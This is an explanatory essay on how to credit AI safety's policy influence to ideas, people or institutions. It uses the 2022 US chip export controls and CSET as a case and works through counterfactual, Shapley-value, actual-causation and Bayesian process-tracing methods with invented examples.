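# Ideas, People or Institutions: How to Tell What Gave AI Safety Its Influence

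## What it means to credit an idea, a person or an institution

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give them. Proposals from the field have appeared in legislation, in AI companies' internal rules and in the research agendas of others. Their influence is hard to explain because particular researchers wrote the proposals, particular institutes paid those researchers, and some of the researchers later took jobs in government. Observers of the same events may therefore credit the idea, the researcher or the institute.

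### From a think tank to a federal rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule can be traced partly to Saif Khan, who trained in physics and law and became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could not run advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that those governments should by default deny export licenses for the most critical equipment. Khan then joined the White House as a director for technology and national security (IFP, *Saif Khan*). According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*,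 he and several former CSET colleagues set about turning their ideas into policy there.

Suppose a researcher developed a proposal at an institute and then took a government post, and much of the proposal appeared in a rule. Assigning credit means asking what would have happened without the proposal, the researcher, the institute or the government post.

Equipment controls would have had sponsors even without the paper. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced Dutch machines out of China, and Khan and Flynn praised a Dutch refusal to renew an export licence for one as a start on their approach. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, also recommended equipment controls, though it was not a wholly separate source because CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on it. The paper also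 doesn't explain the other half of the rule, which cut off the best chips. Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, since a ban would push Chinese buyers towards Chinese factories. WIRED reports that some officials came to support cutting off the best chips in 2021, when they judged that keeping China dependent on American supplies was no longer enough.

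Without Khan, the White House would still have had Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, all from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who came from the commission. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill was central to getting the policy through. CSET itself opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. If the money had gone elsewhere, CSET's scholars might never have met, or they might have written much the same papers at other think tanks. I know of no record that could settle which would have happened.

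Sources also disagree about whether the chain belongs to AI safety at all. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) named longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, as key players in the decision, but conceded that many commentators attributed it to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. The former officials in WIRED's account had different motives. Some were explicitly thinking of artificial general intelligence, a system better than humans across all intellectual fields. Others feared automated hacking or engineered pathogens, and still others were thinking about a Chinese supercomputer and hypersonic missiles. How much credit AI safety work can take for the rule depends partly on whose motives one counts.

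### The three channels and the organisations that recur

AI safety work can affect an outcome through three channels: an idea, a person or an institution. An idea works through its content, so a reader who has never met the author can act on it. A person brings skill, judgement and contacts, and can take them from job to job. An institution supplies money, jobs and reputation, which outlast any one employee.

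Ideas, people and institutions overlap. A book conveys an idea, but its author may have more influence by briefing ministers than the book has on its own. A fellowship programme is an institution that places people in posts. Khan's role at the White House combined an argument, an expert and an office, so his case alone is not enough to separate their effects.

The organisations that matter most in this history fall into more than one of these categories. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Many of those members came to regard AI as one of the gravest risks. Open Philanthropy is the movement's best-known large funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent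 in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

CSET studies technology and national security. RAND is a much older research organisation that often works for government clients. Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run it. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of a research group at Oxford. It studies how states and companies should handle advanced AI and trains people to work on the question.

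The Horizon Institute for Public Service moves people into policy jobs more directly. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and quoted a critic who called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it pursues no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for ideology. Even if that is right, it is unclear how Horizon contributes to AI safety's influence, because a fellow who held AI safety views before applying got the job through Horizon but may not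 have got any of those views from it.

### Four questions that sound alike

The counterfactual effect of an idea, person or institution is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what happened and Y₀ is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe Y₀ for the same case, so every method for assigning credit either estimates it or does without it.

People who ask whether CSET "caused" the chip rule may have any of four questions in mind:

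1. Did it matter at all?
2. Would the outcome have failed without it?
3. How much sooner did the outcome come because of it?
4. What share of the credit is due to it?

Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with think tanks, shows how far the answers can differ. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that President Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited on 2 August, and China responded with large military exercises. Later that month officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two flagship AI chips to China. A former official said that steps already well under way "became all the more urgent". On this account the visit mattered because it may have brought the controls forward by some weeks or months, though they would very probably have come without it. It would still be odd to give Pelosi a share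 of the credit for designing them.

Credit can depend mostly on timing. If someone brings forward by a year a rule that was coming anyway, the counterfactual effect is only one year of the rule. Sometimes, though, a delay means missing an opportunity. When the United States announced its chip export controls, Nvidia was about to begin full production of a stronger chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese firms could acquire it. Acting early can also have drawbacks. Two months after the announcement, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether the United States had squandered future leverage over China by acting when it did, and how officials had weighed acting alone at once against taking more time to win over allies.

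Whether an outcome would have happened anyway depends on how specifically one describes it. Some further tightening of chip controls on China in 2022 looks likely even without CSET, because the Trump administration had already blacklisted the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019 and, in 2020, used the foreign direct product rule to restrict goods made abroad with American technology. A rule that denied China the best AI chips altogether, and applied the same provision to them, is a much more specific outcome, and the case for CSET's importance to it is stronger. A critic and an admirer of CSET can both be right if they use "the export controls" to mean different outcomes.

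The answer is also rarely a simple yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specific rule had a 70 per cent chance of appearing by the end of 2022 with CSET in existence and a 40 per cent chance without it. CSET then raised the chance by 30 percentage points. That is a large effect whether or not the rule appeared, and the rule's appearance does not increase it to 100 points.

Dividing credit into shares assumes that the causes' contributions add up to a whole. They may not if one cause works only when another is present, or if either would have been enough alone.

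### Removing someone and replacing them

"Without" is ambiguous when applied to a person. It can mean that the person's job goes unfilled, or that the next-best candidate takes it. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If Sophie left and nobody replaced her, ten more people would die each week. But charity jobs are competitive, so someone else would have had hers, perhaps a slightly less efficient worker who saves nine. In that case, Sophie makes a difference of one life a week.

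MacAskill used the example to argue about careers, but it also gives a rough way to separate a person's contribution from an institution's. Nine of the ten lives depend on the post and on a supply of people able to fill it, while only one depends on Sophie. If a historian imagines removing an official and finds that everything collapses, that shows someone had to do the job, but it does not by itself show that it had to be that official.

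The subtraction is more complicated in practice. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that whoever takes Sophie's job leaves another one open, which someone else fills in turn, and that the consequences at every step should be counted. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that had popularised the argument, drew back from it in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It noted that an employer may find no suitable substitute, that the top candidate is often much better than the runner-up, and that a runner-up who loses the job is free to do useful work elsewhere. All of these tend to make the person matter more than the simple subtraction implies. 80,000 Hours called the typical size of the effect highly uncertain and apologised for having sometimes presented the matter too simply.

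Nobody has published the shortlist for Khan's White House post. If the runner-up was another CSET scholar with the same views, replacing Khan would have changed little, and the credit belongs to the idea or to CSET. Replacing Khan with a generalist could have changed a lot, since the hardest part of export controls like these is getting the technical parameters right, according to former export control officials who spoke to The Wire China.

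The distinction also applies to the other two channels, though people forget it there. If Khan and Flynn had written nothing, officials would have worked from the next-best proposal, quite possibly the commission's. If Open Philanthropy had turned CSET down, the $55 million would have paid for something else, which might have had its own effects.

### Attribution, contribution and who is asking

Attribution assigns a share of an outcome to a cause, while contribution claims only that the cause helped to produce it. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Whose Impact Is It, Anyway?* explains the difference with a story from the legal scholar Paul Brest. Villagers are pushing a boulder up a hill, you join them, and it reaches the top. You know you pushed, but you may never find out whether the boulder would have got there without you. A national campaign for a new law has the same problem,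 because there is no second nation to serve as a control group.

Professional evaluators often use "attribution" in a slightly different sense. The Institute of Development Studies' *CDI@10* says the view that measuring impact means measuring a programme's net effect comes from the American evaluation tradition. Net effect is another name for counterfactual effect. It is a valid measure, but it is a share of the credit only if the effects of all the causes add up to the total.

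Contribution is the safer claim, but it can be true of so many parties that it tells the reader little. CSET contributed to the chip rule, and so did the commission, Trump's Commerce Department and the Chinese air force. ProMo-Cymru quotes a development blogger's complaint that the word is "far too often used as a get-out clause" by people who want to imply that they caused a good result without working out how. Anyone who claims a contribution still needs to explain the steps by which it happened and give some idea of its size.

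On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) argues that confident testimony from enough well-placed people should count as evidence of impact. The adviser to policy institutes who wrote it had spent two decades telling clients that attribution was "a mirage". He changed his mind after interviews about a World Health Organization research alliance, in which ministers and senior researchers told him confidently that certain changes would not have happened without it. Such testimony should count for something, but these witnesses were, as he says himself, protagonists of the stories they told, and taking part in the events could not show them what would have happened without the alliance.

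The same adviser found that funders differ in what they will accept. Those who see themselves as political actors rely on the judgement of insiders, while those who see themselves as technocrats or backers of research want frameworks and indicators. Both still have to decide where the next grant goes, so they need to know what their money added, including whether another donor would have paid. A historian has to explain why this rule appeared in October 2022 in the form it did. Vaessen makes a similar point about evaluation in *Dealing with attribution in an increasingly interconnected and policy-saturated world*, where he ranks "why" and "how" at least as high as "what". If another foundation was ready to finance CSET, a funder should heavily discount the value of Open Philanthropy's $55 million, but a historian should still give that money full weight because it paid the salaries.

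## Why joint causes may have no separate shares

The effects of money, arguments and skilled people often don't add up the way costs do, so a foundation that pays a third of a campaign's costs can't necessarily claim a third of the credit for the law that follows.

A rectangle 3 metres wide and 4 metres long has an area of 12 square metres, but no part of that area is due to the width alone. If either side shrank to zero, the whole area would disappear. Crediting each side with the area that would be lost without it would therefore give a total of 24 square metres, twice the actual area. We can still ask how much area one more metre of width would add, but the answer, 4 square metres, depends on the length.

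Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made the same point about genes and environment using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by volumes of mortar and brick. He concluded that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can say how much of it each one produced.

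Some joint causes do have separate shares. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. We can use classical physics to work out which did more, because separate laws give the gravitational and electrical forces, and the two forces add.

Causes are additive when each has the same effect whatever the others are doing, and they interact when the effect of one depends on whether another is present. The same events can be additive by one measure and interactive by another. Suppose two lobbyists work on different members of a parliament, and one wins five votes and the other three. Their votes add up to eight. But if the bill needed exactly eight more votes, losing either lobbyist would have defeated it, so we can't use the vote count to work out how much of the law each produced.

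Comparing many events may not solve the problem. A researcher could collect a hundred policy campaigns and use the analysis of variance, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variation in success goes with differences in ideas, people and institutions. Lewontin's paper is mainly a criticism of using this method in genetics, because the result depends on the mix of cases in the sample. If every campaign had a think tank behind it, think tanks would account for none of the variation, even if no campaign could have succeeded without one. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that separate credit for genes and environment makes no sense in a single case, and doubts that the analysis of variance measures causal power across many cases either.

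Lewontin wanted biologists to study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He plotted one for fruit flies, using data on larval survival at three temperatures. Many of the strains' lines crossed, so which strain did better depended on the temperature. For AI safety, the equivalent table would give the chance of a policy for every combination of channels.

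### A worked example with three channels

Suppose three things can contribute to a new AI rule: an idea (a detailed proposal), a person (an expert inside government) and an institution (a think tank that pays for the work). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Channels present | Chance of the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Idea | 10% |
| Person | 0% |
| Institution | 0% |
| Idea and person | 40% |
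| Idea and institution | 30% |
| Person and institution | 10% |
| All three | 90% |

Start with all three and remove one at a time:

- Without the idea, the chance falls from 90 to 10, so the idea's counterfactual effect is 80 percentage points.
- Without the person, it falls from 90 to 30, an effect of 60.
- Without the institution, it falls from 90 to 40, an effect of 50.

These effects sum to 190 points, although there were only 90 to explain. Each figure correctly measures how much lower the chance would have been without that channel. But the points that idea and person produce only in combination disappear when either is removed, so both figures include them. Measuring what each channel adds on its own to an empty field instead gives 10, 0 and 0, which leaves 80 points unattributed.

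Those 80 points come from interaction. In the table, idea and person together reach 40 points, 30 more than the sum of their separate effects (10 and 0). Idea and institution together reach 30, a surplus of 20, and person and institution together reach 10, a surplus of 10. The idea's own 10 points and these three surpluses add up to 70, so the remaining 20 points appear only when all three channels are present.

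The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides up the whole 90. It adds the channels one at a time and credits each with the rise in the chance when it is added. Each channel's credit depends on the order, so the rule averages the credit over all six possible orders of the three channels.

| Order of arrival | Idea adds | Person adds | Institution adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, person, institution | 10 | 30 | 50 |
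| Idea, institution, person | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Person, idea, institution | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Person, institution, idea | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Institution, idea, person | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Institution, person, idea | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 250 | 160 | 130 |
| Average (sum ÷ 6) | 41.7 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

In the top row the idea raises the chance from 0 to 10, the person raises it from 10 to 40, and the institution raises it from 40 to 90. Every row adds up to 90, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

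The general formula for contributor *i* among *n* contributors is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *S* ranges over every group without *i*, *s* is the number of members in *S*, and *v(S)* is the chance when only that group is present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. For the idea, the formula gives ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 40 + ⅙ × 30 + ⅓ × 80 = 41.7.

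A shorter calculation gives the same numbers and makes their assumption easier to see: it splits every surplus equally among the channels that produced it. The idea keeps its own 10 points and gets 15 of the 30 it produced with the person, 10 of the 20 it produced with the institution, and a third of the 20 that all three produced together, which again makes 41.7. The person gets 15 + 5 + 6.7 = 26.7, and the institution gets 10 + 5 + 6.7 = 21.7. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the table of chances shows that half of the 30 points the idea and the person produced together belong to the person.

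If the channels had been additive, with effects of 20, 30 and 40 regardless of which other channels were present, removal and the Shapley value would both have given those numbers. Any difference between the two methods' results is therefore a sign that the channels interact.

### Two advocates, either of them enough

Interaction can also make the combined effect of two causes smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two advocates, A and B, campaign for a policy. Either campaign alone would give it a 90 per cent chance, and both together also give it 90. In this case, known as overdetermination, removing either campaign would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of 0, even though the policy would have had no chance if neither advocate had campaigned. A adds 90 percentage points when A comes first and 0 when A comes second, so A's Shapley value is the average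 of the two, 45 points, and B's is the same.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes overdetermination as common when several people jointly produce an outcome, and as a hard problem for counterfactual theories. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on how to assign impact to people and organisations, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half.

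In another version of the story, A's memo reaches the minister on Monday, and she signs. B has much the same memo ready to send on Thursday but hears the news and never sends it. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, even though it would have broken without her.

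In both overdetermination and preemption, the chance is 0 percent with neither advocate and 90 percent with one or both. Removing either advocate alone makes no difference, apart from the three days that A's memo saved, and each advocate's Shapley value is 45 points. So in the preemption case, the Shapley value gives B, whose memo stayed in a drawer, as much credit as A, whose memo the minister signed.

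The difference matters for the chip rule, because Khan and Flynn's paper and the national security commission's later report both recommended equipment controls. If both documents persuaded officials and either would have been enough alone, the controls were overdetermined. If officials worked from the paper and didn't use the commission's report, the report was a backup. A table of chances can't distinguish these cases, but evidence of what officials read and used might.

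### Definitions of a cause that allow for backups

Lawyers and philosophers have tried to define a cause so that A can be one even if removing A would not change the outcome. Most of their definitions apply to guaranteed outcomes, so they don't directly fit the figure of 90 per cent. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds it simplest to assign all the uncertainty to background conditions. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that political conditions are right, with a willing minister and a free slot in the legislative calendar. Either campaign is enough if they are right, and no campaign works otherwise. This reproduces the figures in the table, and the definitions can then be applied to the cases in which conditions were right.

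The philosopher J. L. Mackie offered one such definition in 1965, the INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. A's campaign is insufficient by itself because it needs the right conditions, but the campaign and the conditions together are sufficient. The campaign is a necessary part of that combination because the conditions alone would have produced nothing. The combination itself was unnecessary because B's campaign would have worked in place of A's. A's campaign therefore meets Mackie's definition, and so does B's, by the same reasoning.

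The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set must consist of events that all happened and together guaranteed the outcome, and it must no longer be sufficient if the event is removed. A's campaign and the right conditions form such a set, and the conditions alone are not sufficient, so A's campaign is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B's. Both tests can identify A as a cause because they leave B out of the set, where B's presence would hide A's effect.

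Preemption is harder for the NESS test. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so Claire seems to have caused the death. Wright answers that the poisoning is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern replies that the test never defines "sufficient". Given the poisoning and the drinking, Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act. B's memo raises the same problem, since it too would have been enough if the minister had not already signed.

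Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced such verbal tests with a model. They list the relevant variables and write an equation for how each depends on the others. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call the result perhaps the most prominent current definition of causality. In the version they use, a cause must meet three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
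2. There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if one holds them as they actually were and changes the cause, the outcome disappears.
3. The cause contains no superfluous parts.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit. By the same reasoning, A's memo caused the minister's signature and B's did not.

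When both advocates' campaigns reach the minister, by contrast, the policy still passes if A's campaign is removed and B's is held as it was. It fails only if both are removed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which introduced this version of the definition, gives the example of a forest fire that lightning or a dropped match could each have started. This version treats the lightning and the match together as the cause, and each as only part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, each was a cause in its own right, because those versions also let us test the lightning while imagining that the match had not been dropped.

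These verdicts also depend on the model. If it has variables only for the two throws and the state of the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. To distinguish them, the modeller has to add whose rock hit the bottle. In a policy case, that means knowing which memo the minister acted on. The definition isn't settled either. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals, and notes that some authors have given up looking for a single definition.

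A yes-or-no definition also hides differences of degree. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* sets a cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch before any remaining supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, every supporter is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. With two simultaneous advocates, removing either one makes the other decisive, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the preemption story, A's responsibility is still 1/2, while B has none because B is not a cause.

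Responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on each contributor, so it can rank contributors but can't divide the credit among them. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives lightning and an arsonist a responsibility of 1/2 each when either alone would have burned the forest, which resembles the Shapley split of 45 and 45. But when the fire needed both, each has a responsibility of 1, and the six supporters in the 6–5 election have a total responsibility of 6 for one victory.

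### Parfit's rescuers and Sempere's donors

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed joint action in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that, if all of them had acted differently, the harm would not have happened. This is very close to the joint cause in Halpern's 2015 definition. On either view the two advocates together produced the policy, but neither view includes a measure of how much each contributed.

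Parfit also rejected dividing the joint result by the number of people who produce it. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes the weight of four people on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place. If you count shares, joining is worth 25 lives and leaving is worth ten, so you join. But the miners would have lived either way, and the ten others die because you stayed. Now suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you count shares, you leave, because 50 is more than 25, and the hundred miners die.

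Sempere thinks the counterfactual measure fails when everyone uses it. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors back the expensive project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project would have failed without their money. Each therefore prefers it to a cheaper project worth 10, and together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise Shapley value make the better choice.

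Sempere also points out that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these attractive properties: the values add up to the total, equal contributors get equal amounts, the order of arrival doesn't matter, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. He argues informally that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for people who cooperate.

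The list of properties doesn't determine who counts as a contributor, though. Suppose the worked example also includes the minister who must sign the rule, and the rule has no chance without her. Each surplus is now shared with one more contributor, and even the idea's own 10 points become a joint product of idea and minister. Splitting each amount equally among its contributors gives the minister 30 points, the idea 26.7, the person 18.3 and the institution 15. The idea loses more than a third of its credit only because the analyst now counts the minister.

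The division of credit also depends on how contributors are grouped, as Sempere himself shows. He imagines an Indian state that vaccinates three million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another half a million. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. An analyst who wants to credit "CSET" must likewise decide whether to count it as one think tank or as a director, a funder and a few dozen scholars.

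In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post worth 100 units and three qualified applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. This fits the argument about replaceability, since a larger pool of good candidates moves credit from the employee to the employer. But the two applicants the organisation turned down, who like advocate B were only available, get 16.7 between them, twice as much as the one who did the work.

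Critics also object that Shapley values mislead anyone who has to choose between projects. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the expensive project and can't take it back. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a cheaper project and produce 10. Comparing her share of 7.5 with 10 would send her to the cheaper project and waste Bob's money. Defenders answer that this misapplies the method. A donation that nobody can change is part of the circumstances, so Alice is the only player left and her Shapley value is the full 15. That fixes the example, but only by making her Shapley value the same as her counterfactual effect. The two sides mainly disagree about how often other people's decisions are fixed. Large funders watch one another and adjust their grants each year, so a grant that looks settled today may depend on what the others did last year.

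That objection matters little to a historian, because the choices have already been made. But the historian still has to decide whom to count and how to group them. Shapley values suit partners who agree in advance on who is taking part and how to share the credit. They are weak as findings about the past, because two careful analysts could start from the same table of probabilities and divide the credit differently.

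### Eight combinations, of which history may show two

Every calculation so far started from a complete table of chances, which a historian doesn't have. AI safety's ideas, people and institutions can each be present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the three always appear together, the only combinations that ever occur are all three and none.

Those two rows fit very different worlds. Suppose we observe a chance of 0 with no channel and 90 with all three. In one world, the idea alone would have reached 90, and the person and the institution added nothing. In another, all three were necessary, and any two would have achieved nothing. In a third, any one of them would have been enough. Removing the person would lower the chance by 0 points in the first world, 90 in the second and 0 in the third. A hundred more campaigns with all three channels would give a better estimate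 of the 90 but would not help to choose among these worlds. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of such data can determine the answer.

Only mixed cases, in which one channel is present and another is absent, help an observer tell the channels' effects apart. There are six kinds of mixed case.

| Present | Absent | What a case might look like |
|---|---|---|
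| Idea | Person, institution | An official with no ties to the field reads a published proposal and acts on it |
| Person | Idea, institution | A researcher from the field takes a government post alone and works on a question for which the field has no proposal |
| Institution | Idea, person | A foundation pays for AI policy posts, and outsiders with other views fill them |
| Idea, person | Institution | An author with no employer or grant behind her briefs ministers |
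| Idea, institution | Person | A proposal's champion leaves, and the think tank carries on without him |
| Person, institution | Idea | The same team, with the same money, argues for something else |

The number of rows needed depends on the question. To learn whether a policy would have failed without its champion, one need only compare the case where all three channels were present with the row that has just the idea and the institution. Finding each channel's counterfactual effect takes all three rows with two channels. Shapley values require every row, so a claim about shares of credit needs far more evidence than a claim that someone was indispensable.

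Even a good mixed case is weak evidence on its own. A policy either passes or it doesn't, so we can't tell from one failure without the champion whether its chance was 30 per cent or 60. Other things may also have changed when he left, such as the government or the state of the technology. Lewontin faced a harder version of this problem with human beings, since nobody can raise the same human genotype in several environments, as breeders could with flies. Nobody can copy a parliament either, but two similar parliaments may sometimes receive the same proposal by different routes.

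Each method for studying influence can therefore be judged by which of the six missing rows it supplies. Independent rediscovery may supply a row where the idea is present without the field's people or money. A death or a change of job may supply one where the person is gone but the proposal and the think tank remain. Interviews with people who ran successful campaigns mostly add cases to the row where all three channels were present. Close study of a single case adds no row, but it may distinguish a cause from a backup by showing whose memo was on the minister's desk.

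## Process tracing: testing rival explanations within one case

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case against the traces that each should have left. Political scientists use it for events that happened once, such as a particular tax reform. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story, and a researcher who traces a policy does proceed much like a detective:

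1. State the rival explanations precisely enough that they predict different things.
2. Work out which documents, dates and remarks should exist if each explanation is true, and how surprising they would be if a rival were true.
3. Search for those traces, as hard for the rivals as for the favourite.
4. Raise or lower confidence in each explanation according to what turns up.

Suppose a minister signs a new AI rule on the day she receives advocate A's memo. One explanation is that the memo prompted her to sign. A rival explanation is that her officials had already drafted the rule and the memo had no effect.

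### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four tests. They differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A straw-in-the-wind test can neither confirm an explanation nor rule it out. If A and the minister spoke at the same conference, the memo looks slightly more likely to have mattered, but ministers speak at many conferences. A hoop test is one the explanation must pass. If the memo reached her office after she signed, it can't have prompted her to sign. If it arrived earlier, the explanation passes, but this proves little because ministers receive many memos they never read.

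Smoking-gun evidence confirms an explanation, but the explanation can still be right without it. If the rule repeats an odd phrase from A's memo, the drafters had very probably read the memo. The phrase's absence would be only weak evidence that they hadn't, because drafters usually reword what they borrow. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, as a complete log of everything the minister read before signing might do. Evaluators rarely have such evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess programmes.

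### The tests in numbers

Collier warned readers not to take the four categories rigidly, and later writers treated the differences between tests as matters of degree. The political scientist Andrew Bennett restated the tests in terms of probability in an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing*. He used Bayes' rule, which needs three numbers: the probability of the explanation before the search (the prior), the chance of finding the trace if the explanation is true, and the chance of finding it if the rival is true. The last two are called likelihoods.

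Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memo explanation starts at 0.30 and the rival at 0.70. The odd phrase had a 0.20 chance of surviving into the rule if the drafters used the memo, and a 0.01 chance of appearing if they didn't. If the phrase is there, the memo explanation rises to

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.060 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.90

If it is not there, the likelihoods become 0.80 and 0.99, and the explanation falls only to

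(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.240 ÷ 0.933 ≈ 0.26

The same arithmetic covers all four tests.

| Test | Trace | Chance if the memo prompted her | Chance if it played no part | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A and the minister shared a conference | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | The office's records show the memo arriving before she signed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
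| Smoking gun | The rule repeats an odd phrase | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | A full log lists the memo and no draft by officials | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Passing the hoop test raises the explanation's probability from 0.30 to 0.45, while failing it lowers the probability to 0.04. Finding a smoking gun raises the probability much more than not finding one lowers it. But a researcher can't simply choose to look for smoking guns, because with these numbers the phrase would turn up only about 7 per cent of the time. Most searches for it would leave the probability at 0.26, close to the original 0.30.

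Fairfield and Charman (2017), a political scientist and a physicist, argue in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* for dropping the four tests, because evidence supports an explanation by degrees and the likelihoods already express how much. They also insist that researchers compare an explanation with concrete rivals, not with the bare claim that it is false. In their example, the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

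The odd phrase in the minister's rule has the same weakness. Suppose the rival explanation is that advocate B copied the phrase into his own memo, and the minister acted on B's memo. The phrase might then have a 0.15 chance of reaching the rule without anyone in the ministry reading A's memo. Finding the phrase in the rule would raise the probability of A's explanation only from 0.30 to 0.36.

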